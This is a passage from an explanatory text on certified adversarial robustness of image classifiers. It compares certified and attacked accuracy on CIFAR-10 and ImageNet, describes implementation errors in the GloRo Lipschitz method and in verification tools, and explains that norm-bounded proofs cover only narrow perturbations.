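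| Dataset and budget | Undefended, clean | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 97.9% | 41.8% (trained with generated images) | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.14 | 97.9% | 81.7% (Lipschitz) | no standard ranking |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 97.9% | 65.5% (smoothing) | about 85% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | 88.6% | 71.1% (smoothing) | no standard ranking |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0 | 88.6% | 54.3% (smoothing) | no standard ranking |
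| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 88.6% | no comparable result | 59.7% |

The two ImageNet results use different norms and are not comparable, so 71.1% doesn't mean that certified models have overtaken adversarially trained ones. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows perturbations twelve times as long as an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 does. The certified figures and the figures under attack also come from different networks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how loose the proofs are.

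At a radius of 1.0, smoothing certifies far more ImageNet images than the best Lipschitz network, which reaches 22.4%. But the Lipschitz network needs only one run per image, and its guarantee has no built-in chance of error. The smoothing method also used larger training sets, and Carlini and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images.

### Errors in the proofs

A robustness guarantee proved for real numbers can fail in a program that rounds them. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check that found exploitable errors in the code for GloRo, a well-known Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many had adversarial examples within that distance. Another common mistake is to estimate a layer's Lipschitz constant with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping early underestimates the constant, which makes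 the certified radius too large.

Verification tools make mistakes too. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers now include problems with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find, to catch tools that falsely claim a proof.

### Changes outside the chosen norm

Even a correct proof covers only the perturbations it describes. A proof for an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers changing one pixel value by 255 brightness levels, or a thousand values by about 8 each. It usually doesn't cover shifting the picture sideways by one pixel or putting a bright sticker in the scene.

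Researchers can prove robustness to other changes that they can describe mathematically, but so far the ranges covered are often tiny. One benchmark in the 2026 competition tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. Examples of the permitted movements are a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees.
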